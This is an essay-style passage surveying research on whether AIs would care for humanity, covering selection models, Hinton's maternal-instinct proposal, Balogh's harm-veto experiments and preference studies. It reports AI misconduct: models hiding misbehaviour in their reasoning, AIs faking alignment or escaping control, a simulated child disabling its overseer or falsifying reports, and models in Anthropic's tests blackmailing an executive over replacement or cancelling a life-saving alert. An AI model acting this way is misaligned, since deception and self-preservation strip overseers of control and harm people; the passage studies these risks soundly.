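Besides choosing which AIs to restore, people could refuse computers or further training to AIs that they judged to be self-directed. In Lo and Zhao's model of this, evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, and penalised AIs leave fewer copies. An AI can respond by serving people, which reduces its growth by 10%, by learning to look aligned, which reduces it by 15%, or by escaping human control and copying itself elsewhere, which reduces it by 20%. AIs that look aligned or escape are never penalised. The table shows the growth of each type, where 1 is the growth of a self-directed AI that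 nobody penalises.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Looks aligned | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

In this example, real alignment does best when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A 10% penalty is too weak to remove the advantage of self-direction. A 90% penalty favours AIs that only look aligned, because honest AIs are sometimes penalised by mistake, and a penalty that large hurts them badly.

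This model doesn't require any AI to scheme. AIs that pass the test leave more copies, including those that pass without being helpful. This answers part of Boudry and Friederich's objection that deception presupposes selfishness. The result depends on evaluators never catching an AI that has learned to look aligned. If better tests raised the disadvantage of faking from 15% to more than 19%, selection would favour genuinely aligned AIs even under the heaviest penalty.

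A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited by Lo and Zhao, already provides some evidence of the problem. Developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. This happened during training, not through competition between lineages, but both processes reward AIs based on what the evaluator sees.

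Penalties also stop working once people lose control over copying. Suppose serving people leaves an aligned lineage with 5% fewer copies each cycle than a self-directed one, and people don't direct their help to aligned AIs. The aligned lineage's size relative to the self-directed one then falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation. The decline can be much slower if people still direct some of their help to aligned AIs. In such simulations, the average aligned share was at least 0.87 over the first human generation, even where it would eventually fall to 0.20. People measuring the share during that time might conclude that the AIs were safe.

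### How much depends on the assumptions

Lo and Zhao chose their numbers as illustrations, and say that their thresholds aren't forecasts. They have no data on real lineages. Nobody has recorded how often a failure destroys every copy of an AI that people don't restore, so p could be almost anything. In their equation for the human population, Lo and Zhao also assume that AI activity helps or harms people, without explaining how.

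To test how much the result depends on the values chosen, they drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered reasonable, assuming no rewards and no self-repair. The aligned share was high enough for people to survive in only 2.4% of them. This figure rose to 99.7% when they changed four of the ranges to favour alignment, and to 36.4% when they kept the original ranges but added a reward of 20%. These percentages describe the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival. The effect of rewards is more informative, because it suggests that rewarding helpful AIs in normal times could do far more than restoring them after disasters.

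The assumption that copies act independently may be the most doubtful. A lineage can keep a fifth of its copies aligned only if they don't all do the same thing, yet copies that share weights might behave much alike. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case where all the copies in a lineage make the same choice in each cycle. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example with p at 0.02 and c at 0.1, it favours none when s is 0.9. Even with perfect targeting, it favours full alignment only if a is below about 0.006. Real copies do different jobs for different people, so their choices would probably be neither fully independent nor identical.

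### What the surviving AIs would want

Selection acts on what an AI does, so a lineage could evolve to help people without valuing humanity's survival for its own sake. Its copies might calculate that helping benefits them, or help out of habit without knowing why. They might also come to value humanity's survival for its own sake, much as people evolved to love their children without caring about their genes. An AI with this value could keep it after people stopped being useful, but if its lineage still had rivals, selection would then favour copies in which the value was weaker.

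Such a value might not extend to all of humanity either. Selection would favour AIs that served whoever could restart them. If only a few hundred engineers at a handful of companies could do so, an AI could be devoted to them and indifferent to everyone else.

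## Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts

Developers could try to build in a concern for people that would last after the AI stopped needing them, instead of waiting for natural selection to produce helpful AIs. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested in August 2025 that developers model this concern on maternal instincts.

Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, describes Hinton's talk at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. Hinton expected any smart AI to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thought companies would fail to keep it submissive, because it would be much smarter than people and could control them as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He proposed giving AIs "maternal instincts" instead, so that they would still care about people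 after becoming more powerful than them.

In an interview with Zhao (2025) that December, Hinton said he had held this view for only a few months. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he repeated it in a 2026 talk in Toronto, saying that AIs should care more about us than about themselves and calling the idea "the best I can do here, so far". In October 2026 he told The Telegraph that humanity would be "toast" without such care, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

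Hinton's proposal rests on three claims: that a mother and her baby are the one familiar case of a less intelligent being guiding a more intelligent one, that developers could build this kind of care into an AI, and that an AI with such care wouldn't want to remove it. If all three are true, V could be large enough for people to survive even if S is zero. But it wouldn't be enough for the AI to care about people more than about itself, because it might place no value on its own existence and still want puppet shows more than it wanted people.

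### What a baby can get its mother to do

A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't choose where the family lives or overrule her when she is wrong. It influences her because she wants it to be well and takes its crying as a sign that something may be the matter. The example shows that a much more capable being can willingly look after a weaker one, which is what matters most for survival. It is weaker evidence that people would control a motherly AI in any sense they would recognise.

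Mothers aren't quite the only example either. People pay for surgery on cats that aren't related to them and do nothing useful for them. They also neuter their cats and decide when to have them put down.

Hinton mentioned that mothers feel social pressure, as well as an instinct, to care for their babies. Relatives and neighbours may notice if a mother neglects her child, and a court can take the child away. Nobody could put such pressure on an AI more powerful than everyone else, so its own concern for people would have to be enough.

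### How parental care starts and stops

A female rat that has never been pregnant usually avoids newborn pups, but after living with some for about a week she starts to gather them up and keep them warm. A rat that has just given birth does this at once because the hormones of late pregnancy and birth have prepared her brain. One of these hormones, oxytocin, also helps a ewe bond with her lamb. The ewe learns her lamb's smell within a few hours of the birth and then drives other lambs away. Shepherds can often get a ewe whose lamb has died to adopt an orphan by dressing it in the dead lamb's skin.

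Parents respond to cues that usually come from their own young, but other creatures can produce the same cues. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick much bigger than itself, partly because the chick's rapid calls sound like a whole brood of hungry warblers. Konrad Lorenz suggested that people feel tender towards anything with a large head, big eyes and round cheeks, which would include puppies and dolls. Cues also let people care for children who aren't relatives. Adoptive parents can love a child as much as birth parents do, and men's hormone levels also change when they look after babies.

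Kin selection explains why such tendencies spread, but it doesn't favour caring in all circumstances. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that a human mother's commitment to a newborn has always depended partly on her circumstances. Children take so many years to raise that mothers needed help from fathers, grandmothers and others. When food or help was lacking, some abandoned a baby, usually soon after birth, before they had become attached to it. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, parents left large numbers of babies at foundling homes, where many died. Hrdy doesn't treat these mothers as lacking a normal instinct, and a woman who gave up one baby in a bad year might be devoted to another born in a better year.

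An AI would need to care about people as strongly as a parent cares about a child, whether or not it got anything in return. It would also need to copy parents' ability to care about children who aren't relatives. Its concern shouldn't weaken in hard times, as Hrdy found a mother's can. An AI short of energy would have the most to gain by taking what people live on, so its concern would need to be most reliable then. It also shouldn't copy the ewe's hostility to other lambs, which in an AI might mean protecting its own users at everyone else's expense. If the AI responded only to cues, such as smiling faces or messages of thanks, it could satisfy its concern by producing the cues without the people.

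### Mammalian values

Nine years before Hinton's talk, Sarma and Hay (2016) proposed in *Mammalian Value Systems* using animal emotions as a guide for AI. They divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, the effects of human thought, and several thousand years of culture. They suggest that an AI could start with a rough version of the mammalian part and refine it by watching what people do.

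Their example is a household robot that knows a family's pet is nutritious but doesn't know that the family loves it, and so serves it for dinner. A robot that started out expecting mammals to form attachments might avoid this mistake. In general, a better first guess about people's values would let an AI learn from fewer examples and do less harm while learning.

Sarma and Hay use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional brain systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The care system produces tenderness towards offspring and involves oxytocin and part of the hypothalamus. A designer following Hinton would want care without rage, but the systems may be hard to separate. In Sarma and Hay's account, seeking enables all the others, and the pain of separation drives animals towards relationships that stimulate care.

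A good model of mammalian feeling would help an AI work out what people want, but wouldn't by itself make the AI want the same things. An indifferent AI could use the same model to predict people's behaviour or manipulate them. Sarma and Hay build on a design by Stuart Russell in which the machine's purpose is already to realise human values.

### Training a network to avoid harm

Balogh (2026) implements part of Hinton's idea in a very small working system in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a preprint published in November. Balogh argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. In the experiments, a "mother" network trains a "child" network to take account of other people's needs and then leaves.

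Balogh first shows why the child needs such training. Suppose a network learns only to increase its own expected reward,

J = E[Σ γᵗrₜ],

where rₜ is its reward at step t and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Now label every outcome as harmful or harmless to somebody else. If these labels affect neither the network's rewards nor its inputs, they don't appear in J. Reversing every label therefore leaves each training step the same, and the network ends up behaving in exactly the same way. In Balogh's simulation, the two versions matched to the last bit.

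The proof takes one line, and the theorem nearly restates its assumptions. It still rules out an AI coming to care about people merely by getting better at an unrelated task. Training has to include some signal that depends on what happens to people, which might be as simple as a reward for being thanked. Balogh adds that the theorem leaves open whether richer training can produce care, and whether what a language model has absorbed about care from text has any effect.

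The experiments take place in a "water world" with a few people who become thirsty. When someone asks for water, the child has two steps to bring it. If it succeeds, it earns 3 units of reward as thanks. It can also work on a task of its own, do a faster version of that task for 1 more unit, or replace the water, which is sometimes poisoned. A missed request counts as a "lapse".

The child learns a measure that scores each action from 0 to 1 by the worst harm that could follow even if the child made the best possible choices afterwards. When someone is waiting, the water is poisoned and two steps are left, a lapse scores 0.2 and a poisoning scores 0.

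| Action | Judged by its immediate effect | Judged by what can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Give the poisoned water | 0 | 0 |
| Do the fast version of its own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

If the child does its own task, nobody is harmed yet, but only one step remains, which is not enough to replace the water and serve it. The child may choose only actions that score at least 0.5, so here it has to replace the water. If several actions pass, it takes the one with the most reward for itself. If none passes, it must choose an action with the highest score.

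The measure sorts every combination of situation and action into 27 roles, according to whether someone needs help, whether the water is clean, how much time is left and how the action relates to the person. One role is giving clean water to the person who asked when one step is left. The roles don't include people's names. A child that had learned to serve "Anna" and "Béla" by name failed a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. With the 27 roles, a measure trained on two people worked in a world of 128 people without further training, and never permitted an unsafe action.

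### Rewards that outbid care

A designer might make harmful actions less attractive instead of forbidding them, for example by multiplying their value by a number below 1. But Balogh proves that a large enough reward can overcome this reduction.

Suppose someone's request is about to run out. In one of Balogh's settings, serving it earns 3, and the future after that is worth about 31.2, for a total of 34.2. Ignoring the request earns 1 from the child's own task, plus a one-off bonus, plus the same 31.2. If the child counts harmful actions at half their value, it lets the person go thirsty when

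(bonus + 32.2) / 2 > 34.2,

which is to say when the bonus is more than about 36. Counting harmful actions at a hundredth of their value raises the necessary bonus to about 3,400, and counting them at a millionth raises it to about 34 million, but some bonus is always enough.

Permanently raising the reward for the child's own task has a different effect, because it also raises the value of a future in which the child keeps helping people. A large enough increase then leads the child to choose harm only if it counts harmful actions at more than about 94% of their value. Subtracting a fixed penalty for harm works less well. With a penalty of 1,000 and thanks worth 3, the child gains more by causing harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 1,003.

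A large enough reward can outweigh any finite V in the same way. Balogh's rule avoids this by removing harmful actions before the child compares rewards. Designers could also limit the rewards. If the value of every action, apart from any penalty, lies between −M and M, a penalty of more than 2M is always enough. So a large V might be enough for an AI whose other goals could never be worth more than a fixed amount to it, while an AI that always wanted more paperclips would need something like Balogh's rule.

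However, a veto depends on having the right list of harms. If the designers misjudged a harm, an AI with a finite V can still weigh it against everything else it knows, while an AI with a veto will avoid whatever is on the list and may do anything that was left off.

### Two thirsty people and a harmful word

Balogh also tested whether a network could keep learning other things without losing its judgements about harm. After each proposed change to the network's hidden layer, a program recalculated the connections that turn activity in that layer into permissions. It accepted the change only if every required judgement was still correct by a set margin. Otherwise it tried a smaller change or made none.

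For this test, Balogh added a second world, in which the child has to answer someone within two steps and saying a particular word causes harm. Balogh then trained the network further to represent harmful and harmless speech in the same way. In one run, the program accepted 48 of 120 changes at least in part and rejected the other 72.

Balogh then ran three protected networks from every starting point where someone was waiting, in worlds of two, three and four people. They completed all 270 speech episodes without saying the harmful word, and caused no avoidable harm in all 486 episodes, which also included the water world. In 54 of the water episodes, the water was poisoned and only one step was left, so the least harmful thing the child could do was let the person go thirsty. Without the protection, two of the networks forbade every action in some situations, and the third permitted the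 harmful word.

No episode lasted more than two actions, and the program had already checked the networks' judgements for every role. The results are good evidence that the protection works when people have listed every kind of situation beforehand, but little evidence about whether it works when they haven't. When Balogh allowed two people to be thirsty at once, the 27 old roles stopped working because they don't distinguish between one person waiting and two. With clean water and two steps left, a child can safely spend one step on its own task if one person is waiting, but not if two are.

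A test that Balogh had registered in advance went less well, and Balogh reports that it didn't pass as a whole. Its measure learned only from immediate effects, and one child in five went on to cause avoidable lapses by working while the water was poisoned. Two of the test's criteria also turned out to be badly chosen.

In another experiment, Balogh gave the child a new action that earned a high reward and falsified the report of what happened to the person waiting. A child whose measure was trained on the reports used this action on almost every step, causing 22 times the unavoidable level of harm while the reports showed none. A child whose measure was trained on people's actual condition caused only the unavoidable harm. The second result is encouraging, but in the water world a program tracks exactly who is thirsty. Developers who train a real AI mostly see what people say and do, which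 is closer to hearing the baby cry than to knowing how the baby is.

### Whether the AI would keep its care

Egan reports that Hinton said at Ai4 that most caring AIs would choose to keep their maternal instinct because they would want people to go on living. Hinton explained the idea more fully at a festival in Tenerife that October, as Magdaleno (2026) reports in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*. A mother whose baby is crying may wish she could sleep, he said, but she wouldn't want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer. He thinks designers should aim for an AI that feels the same way even if it can rewrite its own code.

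This is the argument that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become a staple maximiser, applied to concern for people. Suppose V is 6, S is 0 and K is 5, and the AI considers deleting its concern for people. It predicts that its altered self would let them die. By its present scores, that would gain 5 and lose 6, so it keeps the concern. If V were only 4, the AI would have no reason to keep the concern, but it would already have let people die. So if V is large enough to stop a value-maximising agent from letting people die, it is also large enough to stop the agent from deliberately removing its concern for them.

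The argument works only if the AI cares about people themselves. A parent kept awake by crying wants quiet as well as a healthy baby, and earplugs would provide quiet even if the baby were sick. Similarly, if training had only made signs of human distress unpleasant to the AI, it could end the unpleasantness by deleting that reaction instead of helping people.

Care could also wear away without the AI choosing to remove it. In Balogh's model, a child that keeps learning will eventually start to permit lapses if more than 37.5% of its lessons come from a source that labels everything as fine. The guarantees assume that nothing tampers with the update rule or the veto. Balogh has no general result showing that the child would choose to keep them, and a related result is discouraging. The mother interrupts the child's rewards whenever it tries to do harm. When the child could switch her off,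 it did better by doing so if the reward for helping was less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. For example, if the reward for helping is 3, the child does better by switching her off once the reward for its own task exceeds about 3.7 per step.

An AI that protected its care for people from change would also protect any mistakes in that care. If developers discovered that it had learned a slightly wrong idea of what was good for people, it would have the same reason to resist correction that a mother has to refuse a drug that would make her love her child differently.

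Hinton's phrase "most of them" allows for some AIs that lose their care for people or never had it. He expects the caring AIs to protect us from these. But the caring AIs would also be using some of their resources to look after people, and those who expect natural selection to favour selfish AIs worry that this would put them at a disadvantage.

### Mothers as a metaphor

Some critics dislike the comparison itself. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes the proposal as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity", and Futurism's *Mommy Issues* calls the theory strange. The journalist Chelsea Conaboy argued some years earlier that an automatic maternal instinct is a myth, and that parents of either sex come to care for a baby largely by looking after it. Her criticism applies more to the name than to the plan, since fathers and adoptive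 parents would work just as well as examples for Hinton. If people can learn to care through experience, it is slightly more plausible that a machine could be trained to.

The metaphor is also vague about what the AI would do and how anyone would build it. At Ai4, Hinton said the technical method wasn't clear to him. When someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really," according to Balogh. IBTimes UK likewise says that nobody has a reliable way to ensure that a superintelligent system would put human safety first. Testing would also be hard because an AI might behave better when it detects a test, which Hinton compares to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. These are strong objections to relying on the proposal but not to pursuing it, and Hinton presents it as something researchers should work on.

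Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI, said at the same conference that building collaborative relationships between people and AIs would be smarter than trying to instil human values. Collaboration may well be easier to start, but if it relies on each side having something to offer, it doesn't address Hinton's concern, which is what happens when people have nothing left to offer.

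### Grown-ups in the nursery

The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his framing was wrong because no one should have to give up their dignity. She wants AI that preserves human agency. Her objection would apply even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly, because humans would have as little say in the AI's decisions as a baby has in its mother's.

Stuart Russell has called a similar danger "enfeeblement". He warns that as machines take over more work, people could forget how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could also lose something more basic than knowledge, their own ability to care about things. Caring involves skills that need practice: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to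 it without a guarantee, and making and keeping promises to others. An AI that drafts every letter and always recommends the best option takes away people's chances to practise these skills.

Rousse doesn't discuss Hinton, but cites work on caregiving that could be used to defend his proposal. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that a good caregiver supports a child's growing ability to act independently, without aiming at a fixed result. The writer Brian Christian treats enfeeblement as the result of care that goes wrong and spoils the person receiving it. On this view, a good AI mother would deliberately leave people things to do. Hinton wrote on one of his Toronto slides that the AI should want humans to be happy and to realise their "full but rather limited potential".

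The reply helps, but human children usually grow up to be about as capable as their parents, and at some point it becomes absurd for the parents to go on making their decisions. People living beside a superintelligence might never reach that point. Christian also stresses that carers often override what someone wants now for that person's own good, which is reasonable with a toddler but would be alarming in a ruler whom nobody could remove. Parents let a toddler fall over on the grass but not run into the road. A superintelligence might see many of the choices adults now make for themselves, such as going to war or building another AI, as similar to running into the road.

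## Language models trained on human writing

Nobody yet knows how to build the maternal care that Hinton wants, but present AIs may have picked up some concern for people from human writing, without anyone designing it. Developers first train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next words in billions of documents. Most of the people who wrote these documents wanted to stay alive and cared about somebody else. This is one reason Christiano thinks an AI might care about us slightly.

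### Values without hunger

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen argues that organisms have values because they would die without them. A living body has to keep taking in food and rebuilding itself. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes will spit out a poisonous berry before it can do harm. Heylighen calls this dislike a "vicarious selector", because it rejects a bad action before natural selection can remove the animal. Humans have many such mechanisms, including pain, thirst and attachment to others.

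A language model has no body to maintain. If its data centre loses power, the model stops and does nothing to get the power back. Its goals come from its users. Heylighen therefore sees no reason why it would want to survive, dominate people or get rid of them. He thinks servility is the more likely fault, because developers select models for pleasing their users, and chatbots have already encouraged some people in delusions and even suicide.

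A language model learns what people approve of. It will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong", because people usually finish such sentences that way. Developers then reward answers that human raters like, which strengthens the tendency. Heylighen says the model ends up with "acquired preferences" instead of inherent values. He thinks a model asked to maximise paperclip production would plan machinery and materials, and would never suggest making paperclips out of people.

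This fairly describes how chatbots usually talk, but human writing also includes war plans and the thoughts of fictional murderers, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue those too. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 language models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had learned only to predict text favoured their own group and disparaged outsiders, as people do, and so did some models with further training. A model can therefore learn people's loyalty to their own group along with their kindness, and it isn't obvious that an AI would always count humanity as its own group.

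### Too many possibilities to check

Heylighen also argues that nothing intelligent could work like a paperclip maximiser. Suppose a model writes a reply of 500 words and chooses each from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible replies is

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰,

and no computer could ever score them all. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are around 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. An AI that tried to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and would never finish its list.

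Heylighen thinks people and language models avoid this problem because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant. Knowledge and values then develop together, so he concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

The calculation rules out an agent that checks every possibility, but an agent can have a single goal without checking them all. The best chess programs aim only to win, and they learn which positions look promising and ignore nearly all the others. A paperclip maximiser could learn similar shortcuts and deal only with obstacles worth the effort. Intelligence may well need such shortcuts, but they needn't include any concern for people.

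Heylighen's argument is stronger as a description of current AIs. Language models learned many of their shortcuts from human writing, and they learned human values along with them. The single-goal maximiser is therefore a poor model of a chatbot, but we can't infer from this what further training could produce.

### Goals that didn't come from text

Developers now also train models on long tasks, such as repairing software, and reward them for getting the right result. This training could strengthen habits that are useful in many tasks, such as getting round obstacles, whether or not a person would have approved of each step. Developers also give models tools for sending emails or running programs, which let a model act on a preference that a simple chatbot could only express.

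A drive to keep going can arise even if nobody asks for it. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) simulated a bacterium-like body in a dish. A controller with only twenty adjustable numbers steered the body until the controller's time ran out, and then a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. Time ran out twenty times more slowly near food. The controllers got no reward for approaching food and no information about how much time they had left.

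In one version, the share of time the body spent near food rose from 3.4% to between 68% and 86%. In another, the controllers kept the body just inside the feeding zone by pushing backwards almost constantly, without using their sensors at all. Shkolnikov hadn't intended this solution.

These controllers are far simpler than a language model, and developers don't normally train a model by selecting the copies that survive. But the experiment shows that Heylighen's conclusion depends on what people select AIs for. If companies kept whichever agents ran longest, they could end up with agents that acted to keep themselves running, even if they had no bodies and had learned language from human books.

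### Asking a model what it prefers

Researchers can try to measure a model's values by making it choose between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AIs gain the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked each model to reply "A" or "B" to say which it preferred. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

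They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Their method treats the score of each outcome as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the score varies. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the model's answers as closely as possible. If even the best match is poor, the model has no consistent ranking.

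Larger models ranked options more consistently. The largest had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that the team sampled. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

This counts somewhat against Heylighen's claim that no single utility function can capture a language model's values. But a consistent ranking doesn't require a single goal. Someone who cares about friendship, music and peace can also rank 500 outcomes consistently.

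### What a life was worth to GPT-4o

Mazeika and colleagues also compared different quantities of things, such as lives in different countries. They found that a model's score for N units of something usually fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a and b depend on what the units are. Two quantities are worth the same to the model if their scores are equal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was willing to give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is 1 for both countries, this means that b is higher for Japan by ln 10, or about 2.3.

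GPT-4o also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how healthy they are. They say their results include AIs that value their own existence above human wellbeing, but this comparison was between the wellbeing of AIs and the wellbeing of people. It didn't involve a choice between GPT-4o's continued existence and a person's life, and it is hard to say what a healthy year would be for GPT-4o.

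The curve can't show how much GPT-4o would value humanity's survival either. On this curve, a fall in population from eight billion to 800 million loses as much value as a fall from ten people to one. As N approaches zero, ln N falls without limit, so extinction would be infinitely bad, which is presumably not GPT-4o's view. The team fitted the curve to choices between particular numbers of lives, and it doesn't work for the loss of everyone.

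Larger models ranked outcomes more similarly, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learn from much the same text. If so, models can learn rankings that hardly any writer would defend. Few people would say that a Japanese life is worth ten American ones, and GPT-4o itself may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

### Order, wording and the chance to refuse

As GPT-4o's denial shows, a model's answers can depend on how the question is asked. Presenting the options in both orders deals with part of this problem. A model that always picks the first option will then choose each outcome half the time, so the method records it as indifferent. This keeps the habit from looking like a preference, but it can also hide a real preference.

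The wording is harder to correct for. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't reply that all lives are equally valuable or that it would rather not choose. In a 2026 experiment, described below, some models gave very different answers once they could decline. The exchange rates are therefore evidence of how GPT-4o answered forced questions, but may not predict what it would do in another setting, let alone what later models would do.

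### A preference for AI prose

A model's choices can also reveal preferences without anyone asking about them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The model had to recommend a product to buy, a paper for a literature review or a film to purchase. The same five models wrote the language-model descriptions and made the recommendations, and they saw each pair in both orders.

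The team also asked human research assistants to choose between the descriptions, without telling them which came from an AI. The table shows how often each group picked the AI's version.

| What the chooser compared | AI author | Human choosers | AI choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
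| Scientific papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human figures matter because the AI descriptions might simply be better. The human assistants preferred GPT-4's descriptions of the papers and films, so quality may explain part of those results. Quality is a much less likely explanation for the product results, because people usually preferred the human descriptions. However, only 13 assistants took part, with six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary.

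The order of the descriptions also affected these choices. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first option 80% of the time whatever it contains, and chooses the AI's text in 90% of the remaining cases. If the AI's text comes first half the time, the model will choose it 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time overall, which hides most of its preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the effect of order could be very strong. In 27 sets of choices with a record of the order, the rate of choosing the first description ranged from 11% to 92%.

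### Why this isn't kin altruism

AIs might already appear to favour their relatives. If they really did, we would expect a model to favour its own writing most, because its copies have a relatedness of 1 to it, while other companies' models are much less closely related.

Żatuchin tested whether models favour their own text by comparing how each model judged its own text and the other models' text, after adjusting for how much each author's text appealed to the models overall. On average, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6 points. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of 5 points. OpenAI's two models did not particularly favour each other either. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

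Models may favour their own work in other tasks. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, Jiannan Xu found that AIs screening job applicants may prefer résumés written by the same model to those written by people or rival models. Żatuchin found a larger advantage, about 15 points, in an earlier experiment on answering questions. But in that experiment, a model's own text repeated what the model already believed, so the model may have been agreeing with the content instead of recognising the author.

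Even a clear preference for its own text wouldn't make a model altruistic in the biological sense. A model loses nothing by recommending one blender over another, and its choice doesn't help the model that wrote the description make more copies of itself. Nothing suggests that such a benefit produced the preference, either. Familiarity is a more likely cause, since Żatuchin cites evidence that models give higher ratings to text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Laurito and colleagues never told the models who had written what, and *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) points out that the models may therefore not have been responding to AI authorship as such.

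Mazeika and colleagues looked more directly for an interest in kin. They described outcomes in which AIs spread, and scored each outcome by multiplying the AIs' similarity to the model by how much they would spread. This resembles the product rb in Hamilton's rule. The models' preferences were moderately in line with these scores. Preferring that similar AIs spread is closer to kin altruism than liking a product description is, but the models gave up nothing for their relatives in these comparisons.

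Even a mere preference for AI prose could harm people. If AIs made most purchases, human sellers would lose business unless they paid for an AI to write their advertisements. In the terms used here, an AI with this bias would underestimate S, the service people could do for it, regardless of its V.

### When a person stands in the way

Researchers have also tested what models do when a person threatens their work or continued operation. In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI that managed emails at a fictional company. In one scenario, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then read that the company was adopting a more global approach and that an executive named Kyle would replace it that afternoon with an AI that shared the new aims. Other emails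 revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4o did so in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none until the team added to its instructions. Nobody had told the models to threaten anyone. They behaved well when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, but either one alone led to harmful behaviour in some runs.

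The replacement threat is a problem for Heylighen because it led to blackmail even when the new AI would do the same job better. A model can apparently act to protect itself without having hunger or a body. Heylighen could answer that the model was only continuing a familiar kind of story. The Jerusalem Post reports a similar suggestion from Anthropic, that models may learn this behaviour from science fiction in which AIs rebel when someone tries to switch them off. But a model with real tools that blackmails someone harms that person just as much if it is acting out a story.

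In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic says was also more artificial, the executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen. The model could cancel the alert that would bring help, and some models did. This is the most direct test of whether a model would let a person die to protect itself or its goal. When outside testers later ran similar scenarios on newer models, those from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never took the harmful option, while a DeepSeek model nearly always did.

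Anthropic deliberately made harm look like the only way for the model to succeed. The emails implied that honest attempts to persuade Kyle had already failed and that nobody could overrule him in time. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that real deployments "typically offer much more nuanced alternatives". When the models had an ethical way to reach their goals, they preferred it. In another experiment, Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test, so tests may make models look slightly safer than they are.

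### Models that act on principle

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They searched models from six developers for new failures and found several, though none of their main cases was a choice about someone's life.

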